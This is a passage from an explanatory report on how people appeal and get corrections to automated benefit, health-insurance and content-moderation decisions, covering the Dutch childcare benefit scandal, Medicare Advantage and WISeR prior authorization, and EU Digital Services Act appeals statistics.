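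Compensation took much longer than reform. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and agreed to lasting reforms in a federal lawsuit in early 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A separate class action for damages began in 2015. The state fought it through two major rulings before settling for $20 million in 2022. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, about ten years after the first MiDAS accusations. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports about 3,000 plaintiffs, an average of less than $7,000 each.

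### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch case is the only one of the four that involved machine learning, but it is also the hardest to blame on software. For years the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims and demanded the whole year's benefit back, so a missing document could cost parents tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on earlier applications, to predict which new ones were likely to be wrong.

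Officials determined how hard it was for parents to clear themselves, though machine learning helped decide who came under suspicion. The model passed the riskiest applications to officials rather than refusing them itself, and the officials checked them by hand without being told what had made them risky. Even without the model, the tax authority suspected whole groups of parents because of the childcare agency they used. The demand for full repayment came from how officials and judges interpreted the law.

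The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter on the later compensation scheme, lists five signs that the authority was biased against a parent: it stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case, demanded too many documents, investigated the parent with zero tolerance, noticed a gap in the evidence without asking for the missing item, or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Each of these raises the proof a parent needs, whether a person or a model chose the file.

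Appeals to the courts helped little. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the demand for full repayment until October 2019. The share of decisions overturned on appeal before then would have made the authority look fairly accurate, because the court applied the same harsh reading of the law.

### Compensation as a second burden

The government apologised and promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. To get it, parents had to go through another set of procedures: a quick test of whether they were probably victims, then a full assessment of their whole history. They could object to the result and take it to court. Parents with losses beyond the standard compensation, such as a business or a home, had to claim for those separately.

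The first test rejected 14,805 parents who were later recognised as victims in the full assessment, according to the responsible minister's written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). They make up about a third of the 43,753 victims recognised by the end of 2025.

Nearly 70,000 parents received a full assessment, and almost 14,000 objected. Only 92 gained recognition as victims by objecting, but this figure understates how often objections succeeded, because successful ones mostly led to a new calculation or a review of years that officials had left out. Another 3,281 objections had ended in a settlement by the end of 2025, and 8,703 were still open.

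An objection is supposed to take 12 weeks when a committee advises on it, with one possible extension of six weeks. The committee's part alone takes 21 weeks on average. Parents can ask a court to set a deadline for the decision, and courts had set 17,937 by the end of 2025. The agency that runs the compensation scheme missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%.

Parents may also need their own file, which can run to more than a thousand pages. In 2025 it took 91 days on average to black out other people's details and hand a file over, though this fell to 45 days in early 2026. Some parents suspect that the tax authority once labelled them as guilty of intent or gross negligence. If the first search finds no such label, officials will search again, but the parent has to suggest where to look for a document that only the state would have, for example by naming the year, the benefit and any sign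 that a record exists.

When asked how many parents had gone through more than one procedure, the minister replied that finding out would take longer than the time allowed for answering. The agency counted 24 recent cases in which it disadvantaged a parent by departing from the committee's advice, but it doesn't count cases in which departing from the advice helped the parent. Without linked records for each parent, nobody can calculate the full time to correction, even though the scheme reports to parliament several times a year.

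### Waiting for extra damages

Parents wait longest when they claim for losses beyond the standard compensation. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so, and the ministry expected about 26,000. It estimated that the original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to handle the claims, so it is moving parents to two newer routes: SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, and MijnHerstel, the government's own online service.

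At SGH, parents tell their story and the foundation works out the damages from it, while at MijnHerstel parents state what they think they can claim. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, while SGH takes three times as long and has a queue in some regions, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In a set of parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the Dutch member of parliament Moinat (2026) puts the wait before SGH takes up a claim at 180 days. A parent who waited that long could need about nine months in total to get an offer.

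Even so, four out of five parents choose SGH. Some may not trust a service run by the government that wronged them. It is also reasonable to prefer a long wait to working out your own claim, especially after years of having your documents rejected. A measure that counted only days would rank MijnHerstel far above SGH and leave out what most parents evidently care about.

SGH completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of finishing by the end of 2027. In July 2026 it had about 7,250 claims, which would take two years at the current pace even if nobody else applied. According to an undated monthly overview from SGH, 2,880 parents had finished and 275 had dropped out. MijnHerstel also started slowly. In its first half-year, about 2,300 parents signed up and about 75 signed a settlement.

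Since the summer of 2026, parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation. They must make it plausible that the benefit scandal caused each loss and show how large the loss was. For example, a parent who lost a business in 2014 now has to reconstruct why it failed.

By the end of 2025 the operation had cost about €6.9 billion, and the government expected a final total of up to €11.6 billion. The €6.9 billion is almost €158,000 per recognised victim, although it also paid for help for their children and for assessing parents who turned out not to be victims. The average victim received about €40,400 from the full assessment. A family that used every scheme except the one for extra damages got about €117,500 in money and support, according to a government letter republished by 1848.nl, a Dutch parliamentary monitoring service. In October 2026 the minister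 told parliament that each further year would cost about €200 million, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government is expected to miss its 2027 target.

The scheme may also have compensated parents who were not victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026, citing seven people close to the assessments, that there were at least 20,000 such parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that this delayed help for real victims. At €30,000 or more each, the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million.

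The dispute is partly about whether the authority could show that it had written to a parent before stopping the benefit. If it couldn't, this could count in the parent's favour, and NRC's sources think this let too many people qualify. The minister rejects the figure and argues that mailing records prove only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. Settling the matter would require assessing everyone again, which the minister refuses to do because parents have been promised certainty. Whoever has to prove something about ten-year-old letters will often fail, and during the scandal the burden of proof was on the parents. I expect any generous scheme to pay some people wrongly, but 20,000 out of 43,753 would be a lot.

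### Child benefit and travel records in the UK

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), expanded a scheme to stop child benefit for families who seemed to have moved abroad. HMRC checked claimants against Home Office travel records to find people who had left the country and not returned. By the autumn it had stopped payments to about 23,500 families. The matching involved no machine learning.

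The travel records had gaps. A family from Belfast could fly out on holiday, come back through Dublin and drive home without leaving any record of their return. Other parents had booked a journey but never travelled. HMRC then sent families dozens of questions and asked for proof that they still lived in the UK, such as bank statements and letters from a school or a doctor.

It is hard for a parent to prove that she didn't take a flight, because she can't see the travel record and has no boarding pass to use as evidence. HMRC, which runs the payroll tax system, could have seen that many of these parents were still working in Britain. After the press reported on the errors, HMRC apologised, reviewed the cases and found that many families had been eligible all along. It also began checking payroll records and giving people a month to respond before stopping their payments.

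The payroll check catches some errors before they affect a family, and the month's notice lets parents dispute the rest before they lose income, but neither change makes the travel records more accurate. Parents without a job gain less, because they have no payroll record to clear them and still have to collect the letters themselves.

### Automated claims for US veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a tool called Automated Decision Support to process claims faster. It gathers and summarises evidence for the staff who decide on disability benefits. A former VA official told The War Horse that gathering and understanding evidence took about 86% of the time a claim was pending. According to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, a VA official assured lawmakers that people make the decisions and that automation will not deny a claim.

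*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), a November investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, reported VA employees' complaints that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. This doesn't contradict the official's assurance. If the tool overlooks a medical record, a human may refuse the claim as a result, and the veteran then has to find out which record was missed. An earlier inspection suggests that such errors can be common. Fox News reported in 2023 that inspectors found wrong decisions in more than a quarter of 60 automated claims for high blood pressure, though this was a small sample of one kind of claim.

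The Department of Veterans Affairs used software that applied predefined rules to claims by the families of veterans whose deaths were linked to their service. The software handled some claims from beginning to end, with no human decision-maker. In *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the department's inspector general found legal errors in at least 2% of decisions, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. The inspector general also found that the department checked automated claims less rigorously than traditional ones.

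At least 8,000 decisions or letters had other defects, such as missing "favorable findings", the points that the department accepts in the claimant's favour. Under US law these findings generally bind later reviewers, so a widow who knows about them doesn't have to prove the same facts again on appeal. If the letter leaves them out, she may spend months collecting evidence for something the department has already accepted. An accuracy score of 98% would count many of these letters as correct, because the decision itself may be right.

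### Proof, deadlines and money taken early

All of these agencies made people prove facts that the agency could often have checked more easily. Centrelink could write to employers and HMRC could look at payroll records, while their claimants had to search for old paperwork. Sending another letter takes an agency little effort, and the claimant has to do the work of answering it. Claimants also often had to prove negatives, such as that they had no earnings in March, didn't mean to deceive anyone or never left the country, and few people keep evidence of things that didn't happen.

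Deadlines were just as lopsided. MiDAS could look back six years and give someone ten days to explain. In Australia and Michigan, failing to reply counted against people, even though they might simply have moved house or been ill. The Dutch agency owed parents a penalty when it missed its own deadlines, but by June 2026 the Council of State had concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A missed deadline can lose a person their case, whereas the agency just carries on working through its backlog. Lyons and colleagues note that cost, time and ignorance of their rights can stop people from going to court even when an agency has clearly broken the rules.

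Taking money before a review made wrong decisions harder to challenge. Someone whose wages the state has seized may not be able to afford a lawyer, or even a morning off work to visit the office. A Michigan judge later ruled that the unemployment agency can't collect an alleged overpayment while the claimant is appealing it, according to The Michigan Star's *Audit*. Under this rule, the state will sometimes fail to recover money it is owed, and some people may appeal only to delay paying. The protection seems worth those losses where the agency's error rate is as high as it was in Michigan. The case for it is weaker when the system is more accurate, though it would still let families keep their income during a slow appeal.

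## Who appeals a refusal of health care, and how often do they win?

Americans in private Medicare plans appealed only about one in nine refusals of treatment in 2024, but won about four in five appeals. In each case the insurer had refused prior authorization, the advance approval without which it might not pay for a treatment. A refused patient usually goes without the treatment during the appeal, as the British parents went without child benefit while they looked for proof that they had never left.

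To request prior authorization, a doctor's office sends the insurer codes for the diagnosis and treatment, often with medical records. The insurer compares these with its coverage rules, then approves the treatment, refuses it or approves part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Insurers increasingly use software in this process, including AI, but the national statistics don't separate the decisions that software influenced from the rest.

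### Levels of appeal

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each treatment. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans and get a fixed monthly sum per member, however much care the member uses. The Medicare Rights Center notes the concern that this gives insurers a reason to refuse care.

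A Medicare Advantage member or her doctor first asks the plan to reconsider. If the plan upholds its refusal, it has to send the case to an independent reviewer even if she doesn't ask, which spares her a round of paperwork. After that she can appeal to an administrative law judge, then to Medicare's appeals council and finally to a federal court, though the judge and the court only take cases above a minimum value.

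### What insurers report

The fullest count comes from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), in which KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the data insurers send to the government. Insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (roughly 470,000) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals (roughly 380,000).

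Appeal rates and success rates varied widely among insurers. Kaiser members appealed 1.6% of refusals, while CVS members appealed 19.9%. Members won 51% of appeals at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, which may explain some of its difference from the other insurers.

An insurer's refusal rate is a poor guide to how often its members face a refusal. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both issued about 13 refusals per 100 members.

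KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses 2025 figures that insurers had to publish under a new federal rule. In Medicare Advantage, insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, where private insurers cover people on low incomes, and 43% in the Affordable Care Act Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

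The Medicare Advantage figures of 81% and 67% aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't show that appeals became harder to win. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests, not urgent ones, and only the largest insurers, which have 69% of members. The new rule also doesn't require companies to publish how many appeals they received, so KFF had to change its method and weight each company's percentage by its number of members.

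Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One gets 100 appeals and reverses 90 of its refusals, and the other gets 10 appeals and reverses 4. Together they reversed 94 out of 110, or 85%, but the average of their two rates, 90% and 40%, is only 65%. Kaiser resembles the second insurer. It had the lowest appeal rate in 2024, and in 2025 it reversed only 40% of appealed refusals.

Medicare Advantage is the only one of these three markets with automatic outside review. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages plans to look closely at the first appeal. Centene's own figures fit that explanation. In 2025 it reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but only 54% in the Marketplace. The figures don't prove it, since the two markets' members differ in age and need different treatments.

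The new figures also show how long insurers take to make a first decision. The median insurer response to a standard request took about one day, well within the 14 or 15 days then allowed. Undark (2026) reports that shorter limits took effect for most public-sector plans in January 2026. But insurers don't have to publish how long they take to decide an appeal, so patients can't compare plans by how fast they correct a mistake.

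### Refused nursing facility admissions

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examines appeals over admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, typically after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reviewed on appeal. Out of every 1,000 refusals, patients and providers appealed 180 and left 820 unchallenged, and insurers reversed 171.

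The contractor naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, handled half of all requests. It refused 14% of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, attributes the very high overall reversal rate largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals and reversed its refusal in 99.7% of them. But the other insurers must then have reversed about 92% of theirs, so the rate would be high even without UnitedHealth.

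HHS OIG also looked at two more expensive kinds of care after a hospital stay, where the pattern was very different.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | about 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | more than half | about a third | 43% | about 14% |
| Long-term care hospital | almost two-thirds | about a third | 36% | about 12% |

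The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate. Nursing facility patients won more than twice as often as the others, but only a slightly larger share of their refusals were reversed, because so few people appealed.

Insurers called the research skewed, outdated and incomplete. Their trade association, AHIP, told Healthcare Dive that many refusals result from paperwork problems, such as doctors sending incorrect information, and that the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay vary widely. The Better Medicare Alliance, another industry group, said plans had dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024.

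AHIP's paperwork argument is partly convincing. If a hospital leaves out a therapist's notes and sends them with the appeal, the first reviewer may have been right to refuse on the information available. HHS OIG's investigators said their data couldn't show which refusals were inappropriate. But the patient still has to wait in a hospital bed, even if the mistake was clerical. An insurer that reverses 99.7% of appealed refusals could probably have settled most of them by asking for the missing records. The argument also doesn't explain why naviHealth refused more often than other contractors, unless it received worse paperwork or harder cases.

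### naviHealth's prediction software

naviHealth has used a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long she will need care. In 2023 the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth. They alleged that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that more than 90% of the refusals failed on appeal. UnitedHealth maintains that the program is a guide for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to proceed. The ruling settled which claims could go forward, not whether the software had caused wrong refusals.

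A 2024 Senate report, cited by Healthcare Dive, found that refusals rose steeply at UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS after they started using algorithmic tools. The timing is consistent with the families' allegation, but the tools may not have caused the rise. A company that wanted to spend less might have bought software and told its staff to be stricter in the same year.

HHS OIG's 97% covers refused admissions, while the lawsuit over nH Predict is mainly about ending stays early. The figure also includes every naviHealth refusal that patients appealed, whether or not software influenced it, so it isn't the program's error rate. To find out what the program contributed, an investigator would need its estimate for each patient, the reviewer's decision and the outcome.

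### WISeR, an AI pilot in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, extended the requirement to 13 more services in six states under a pilot called WISeR. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or waste, including spinal injections for pain and electrical nerve stimulators.

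Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes how this affected Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle rancher who drives two and a half hours each way to get a spinal injection every three months. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him that he needed approval first, so he had to come back about a month later. He drove ten hours for one injection instead of the usual five hours. Nobody formally refused him the injection, so his extra trip would not appear in any count of refusals or appeals.

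Under WISeR, a doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. But only a denied claim, meaning a bill that Medicare won't pay, can be formally appealed, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). So before anyone can appeal, the doctor has to provide the treatment without knowing who will pay for it. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, she must first give the patient a notice that Medicare isn't expected to cover it. Patients who can't risk having to pay the bill will therefore probably never appeal.

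Resubmissions are appeals in the broad sense, because they ask for a decision to be reviewed, but CMS treats the two separately. If WISeR's official appeal rate turns out to be low, doctors may be accepting the refusals, they may keep resubmitting, or their patients may have given up.

#### Delays and refusals

CMS expects the companies to decide most requests within 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the agency for records about the programme and obtained about 1,000 pages. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the companies missed the target for a significant number of requests in the first months. In an extreme case, one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF.

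Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS later sent to four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, and doctors in Washington complained of blank or incomplete ones from Virtix Health. A doctor who gets a blank letter can't tell which document to add. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical reviews.

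Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. The refusals may have been right, since CMS had picked services it believed doctors overused. In Ohio, Innovaccer's software wasn't ready in time, so the company told CMS it would approve every request automatically until it was. Approval rates from those months are a poor measure of how the AI performs.

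#### How CMS pays the companies

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, whereas Medicare pays its usual contractors the cost of their reviews. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A company gets nothing for a refusal that a doctor overturns by resubmitting or appealing. It gets only one payment per patient for each service, however many times it refuses, and must cover the cost of every review. CMS also lowers the pay of companies with poor scores for accuracy and speed, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF.

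Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and correctly refuses 900 requests for $90,000. It also refuses 100 requests that it should have approved, and doctors get 10 of these reversed. The company is then owed $99,000 for the 990 refusals that stand. If CMS cuts this payment by 5% for poor accuracy, the company gets $94,050, which is $4,050 more than it would have earned without the wrong refusals. With a 10% cut it gets $89,100, which is $900 less. If doctors had got 50 of the wrong refusals reversed, the company would have gained only $250 from them after the 5% cut.

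The $100 fee is invented, and the example leaves out the cost of reviews and CMS's power to withhold payment or expel a company. It still shows how much the safeguards depend on people challenging refusals. A careless company can earn more when refusals are harder to reverse.

#### The clinician's part

CMS says that a licensed clinician, not a machine, makes every refusal. These clinicians work for the companies, according to a CMS fact sheet for providers, and EFF argues that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. Both claims can be true, because the clinician who makes the decision may read each file properly or may mostly confirm what the software suggests. CMS could help show which is happening by publishing how often the software recommended a refusal and how often the clinician disagreed.

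#### Fewer treatments

WISeR seems to have reduced the use of the services it covers. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the programme's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the programme's six states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of the other covered services fell by 22%, compared with 4% elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that prior authorization caused the drop.

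The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful. Some patients may have avoided a useless injection, and others may have lived with pain because their doctor didn't want to send in the forms. If a doctor never makes a request, there is no refusal to appeal, so even a complete record of appeals wouldn't include that patient.

### Why so few people appeal

The people with the best chance of winning an appeal are less likely to file one. In HHS OIG's data, nursing facility patients had by far the best odds and the lowest appeal rate. KFF's figures for traditional Medicare in 2022 follow the same pattern. For non-emergency ambulance journeys, 19.6% of refusals led to an appeal, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. For certain medical equipment, 1.5% of refusals led to an appeal, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded.

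Where appeals are rare, people may be appealing only their strongest cases. But money and staff probably also affect who appeals. An ambulance company that takes the same patient to dialysis several times a week stands to lose steady income, so it has good reason to appeal. A patient who needs a single piece of equipment has much less help with an appeal.

In a 2023 KFF survey, most insured adults didn't know that they could appeal a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Among doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA), the most common reason for not appealing was that they expected to lose, based on past experience. That expectation seems to conflict with the 81% success rate in Medicare Advantage, but doctors deal with many kinds of insurer, and most Marketplace appeals fail.

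The delay also discourages people from appealing. Someone who needs a nursing facility is usually still in hospital, and an appeal can add days to her stay. Healthcare Dive points out that a longer stay can mean a larger bill and a higher risk of infection, while the hospital loses a bed that another patient could use. Going home without the care may seem better, but it leaves any mistake in the refusal uncorrected.

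#### Repeated appeals and staff hours

Patients who win an appeal may soon have to appeal again. Insurers approve nursing facility stays for a limited period, and patient advocates have described members who won an appeal only to get another notice ending their coverage days later. Three such wins would appear in appeal statistics as three successes, although for the patient they are one long dispute. WISeR also requires repeated approvals. Each lasts 120 days, according to CGS Medicare, a regional claims contractor, so someone who needs injections all year has to get about three.

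Doctors' offices do much of this work. In the AMA's 2024 survey, doctors and their staff spent 13 hours a week on 39 prior authorization requests per doctor, or 20 minutes per request. The AMA campaigns against prior authorization, and the survey relied on doctors' own estimates. The 20-minute average covers all requests, and an appeal after a refusal is likely to take longer than a routine form. In Washington, a hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals about WISeR in April 2026. Hanson reports that the hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork, and that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

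Some of the work is trivial but easy to get wrong. CGS Medicare advises doctors to leave out a patient's middle initial because it can cause problems when Innovaccer checks the patient's eligibility. A nurse who correctly copies the full name from the patient's file could therefore delay the treatment.

### Appeals written by AI

Patients can now use AI to write their appeals. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health use the insurer's refusal and details of the patient's case to draft a letter, and a general-purpose chatbot can do much the same. This can cut the writing time from an evening to a few minutes.

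The tools may help even more with understanding the refusal. CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) includes a standard explanation about knee surgery that cites a federal regulation, several sections of the Social Security Act, a chapter of a manual and a national coverage rule. A chatbot could immediately tell the patient what she needs to know, which is that the request didn't include good enough X-rays or scans of her knee.

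An AI tool that drafts appeal letters can't produce a missing X-ray. If AHIP is right that many refusals result from paperwork problems, supplying one missing document will often help more than a well-argued letter. A tool that can search the doctor's records has a better chance of finding that document than one that sees only the patient's copy of the refusal. Someone also has to check the draft, since an invented medical study or a wrong date could cause a good appeal to fail.

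Appeal letters that are easy to write with AI could also overwhelm the reviewers. If people had appealed all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, insurers would have faced nearly nine times as many appeals. If insurers had then upheld the same share of the refusals appealed, the independent reviewer would have received about 790,000 cases instead of about 90,000. Not everyone will appeal, even with AI, but if the share of refusals appealed rose from 11.5% to 23%, the reviewers' work would double.

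I think insurers should bear most of that risk, because they decide how many requests to refuse. A company that reverses 95% of its refusals on appeal can avoid a surge in appeals by approving more requests at the start. Under WISeR, each extra resubmission requires another review by the company but almost no work from the doctor, so AI would make careless refusals more expensive for the company.

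Persistent doctors could also win approval for treatments that patients don't need. The companies can approve a request automatically but need a clinician to refuse it, so approving the fifth attempt may be cheaper than refusing again. Neprash and Barnett found that WISeR's effect on treatment faded between the first and second quarters. Doctors may have learned to document good cases properly, or they may have learned which wording gets weak ones approved.

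Independent reviewers and judges have less control over their workload than insurers do, and they serve everyone who appeals. If their staff doesn't grow with the number of appeals, AI could save patients hours of writing but make them wait longer for a ruling. The delay would also affect people who wrote their own appeals, including those too ill to wait.

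## What do appeals against social media moderation show?

Over two years, social media platforms and other online services in the EU reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions after users complained. Facebook and Instagram typically answer a complaint within an hour, and users usually don't need to provide evidence such as payslips or X-rays. Users who lose can turn to an independent dispute body, but a ruling there can take months, and the platform can ignore it.

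### From removal to ruling

These rights come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024. The process starts when software or a human moderator decides that a post or account breaks the platform's rules. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of software. Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast, which helps block bots. Matching tools find copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. AI estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule, and can remove it, show it to fewer people or pass it to a moderator. An "automated" removal therefore may not involve AI.

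The platform then has to send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission, this statement must give the reason for the removal and the rule or law behind it. heise online's *DSA Report* on the German regulator's work in 2025 reports 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the DSA. People mainly objected to poor explanations for account suspensions and removed posts.

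Next, the user can complain to the platform, which is not allowed to leave the decision to software alone. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a set of questions, asks the Commission how it enforces this ban. The questions cite *Rights without reach* (2025), for which HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the platforms' procedures. HateAid found that missing reference numbers and missing complaint routes made it hard to follow up a report or keep evidence.

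A user who is still unhappy can go to one of nine certified dispute bodies, which charge little or nothing because the platforms cover the costs. The platform has to engage with the dispute body "in good faith" but doesn't have to accept its ruling. The user can also go to court.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a successful appeal. Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, although the nipples were blurred, in line with Meta's rules. In December 2025, the photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin. The centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. Software made 94% of Facebook's nudity removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, so it probably made this one.

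### How much software decides

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects statements of reasons from 367 platforms. In September 2026 it contained 3.8 billion from the previous 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Maynard, who analysed the database, points out that most of the statements come from Google Shopping and concern product listings, so the 43% isn't a figure for social media.

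Social media platforms automate far more. Social Media Today reports that, of the violating content TikTok acted on in the second half of 2025, its systems handled 93.8% without human review. Meta's report on Facebook and its matching report on Instagram (Meta, 2025) give enough detail to compare removals with complaints. The table covers the EU in the first half of 2025, with percentages calculated from Meta's counts.

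| | Removed | Removed automatically | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5 | 35% |
| Instagram posts | 14.3 million | 86% | 10.4 | 37% |
| Facebook accounts | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.5 | 23% |
| Instagram accounts | 43.7 million | 92% | 27.2 | 39% |

Some complaints are about removals before January 2025, so the last two columns are approximate. The degree of automation may also have changed since then, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a move to more advanced AI to enforce its rules.

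Software decides much less where context matters. It made only 11% of Facebook's removals for violence and incitement and 15% of those for bullying. Users who complained about a nudity removal got their post back 55% of the time, compared with 16% for violence and 17% for bullying. Meta doesn't separate complaints about automated removals from complaints about human ones, so its figures don't show whether software makes more mistakes than people do. Software also made 99% of the spam removals, but only 27% of complaints about those succeeded. Complaints about nudity may succeed more often because nudity is easier to settle on a second look than a threat is.

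Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. This was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but it varied widely by language. For posts in Italian, it was 23.1% on Facebook and 6.6% on Instagram. The software may be worse at judging Italian posts on Facebook, or people who post in Italian there may appeal more often. Meta warns that it doesn't restore every wrongly removed post and that not every post it restores was removed by mistake.

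### How many people complain

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. It doesn't give the number of decisions users could have contested, so the appeal rate for the EU as a whole is unknown.

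We can only guess very roughly from the database that users contested about 1% of platforms' decisions. This assumes that platforms submitted statements at the 2026 pace for two years, for a total of about 15 billion. But most of those decisions would concern Google Shopping listings, so this rate is weak evidence about people who lose a post or an account.

Meta's figures are more useful. Users complained about roughly one in ten removed posts, close to the 11.5% of refusals that Medicare Advantage patients appealed, even though complaining on Facebook takes much less work than a medical appeal. Meta's rate is low partly because spammers rarely complain. Excluding spam raises the rate on Facebook from 9.5% to 14.5%.

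The rates for accounts are even more misleading. In six months, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, where it had about 264 million monthly users. Most of the closures were for "account integrity", and many of those accounts must have been fake. Excluding closures for account integrity and fraud, Facebook closed 2.1 million accounts and received 40 complaints per 100 closures. It reversed 31% of the closures that users complained about.

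Leaving aside closures for integrity and fraud, Instagram closed 6.4 million accounts, about half of them automatically. Users complained about roughly half of these closures, and Instagram reopened the account in 51% of those cases, so about a quarter of the closed accounts came back. People evidently appeal in large numbers when they care about what they have lost and can complain easily.

They also get an answer quickly. The median decision on Facebook and Instagram together took about 54 minutes, though Meta doesn't publish how long the slowest ones took. People whose accounts Meta has closed can't use the service while they wait. It is also unclear how carefully anyone reviews a complaint in that time. KPMG (2026) compared audit reports on large platforms and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially the handling of internal complaints.

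Very few people take a rejected complaint to an outside body. In the first half of 2025, Facebook rejected roughly 4.4 million complaints about removed posts and closed accounts and received only 491 rulings from outside dispute bodies, about one for every 9,000 rejected complaints.

Many people don't know they can take an appeal beyond the platform. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, recalls that when the first dispute bodies opened, most people in the EU had no idea they existed. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, which received 128 disputes from individuals on the day it launched its latest report, more than on any other day. In July 2025, dispute bodies asked TikTok to tell its users about them more clearly. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but didn't reply when they asked again in December.

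### What counts as a win at Appeals Centre Europe

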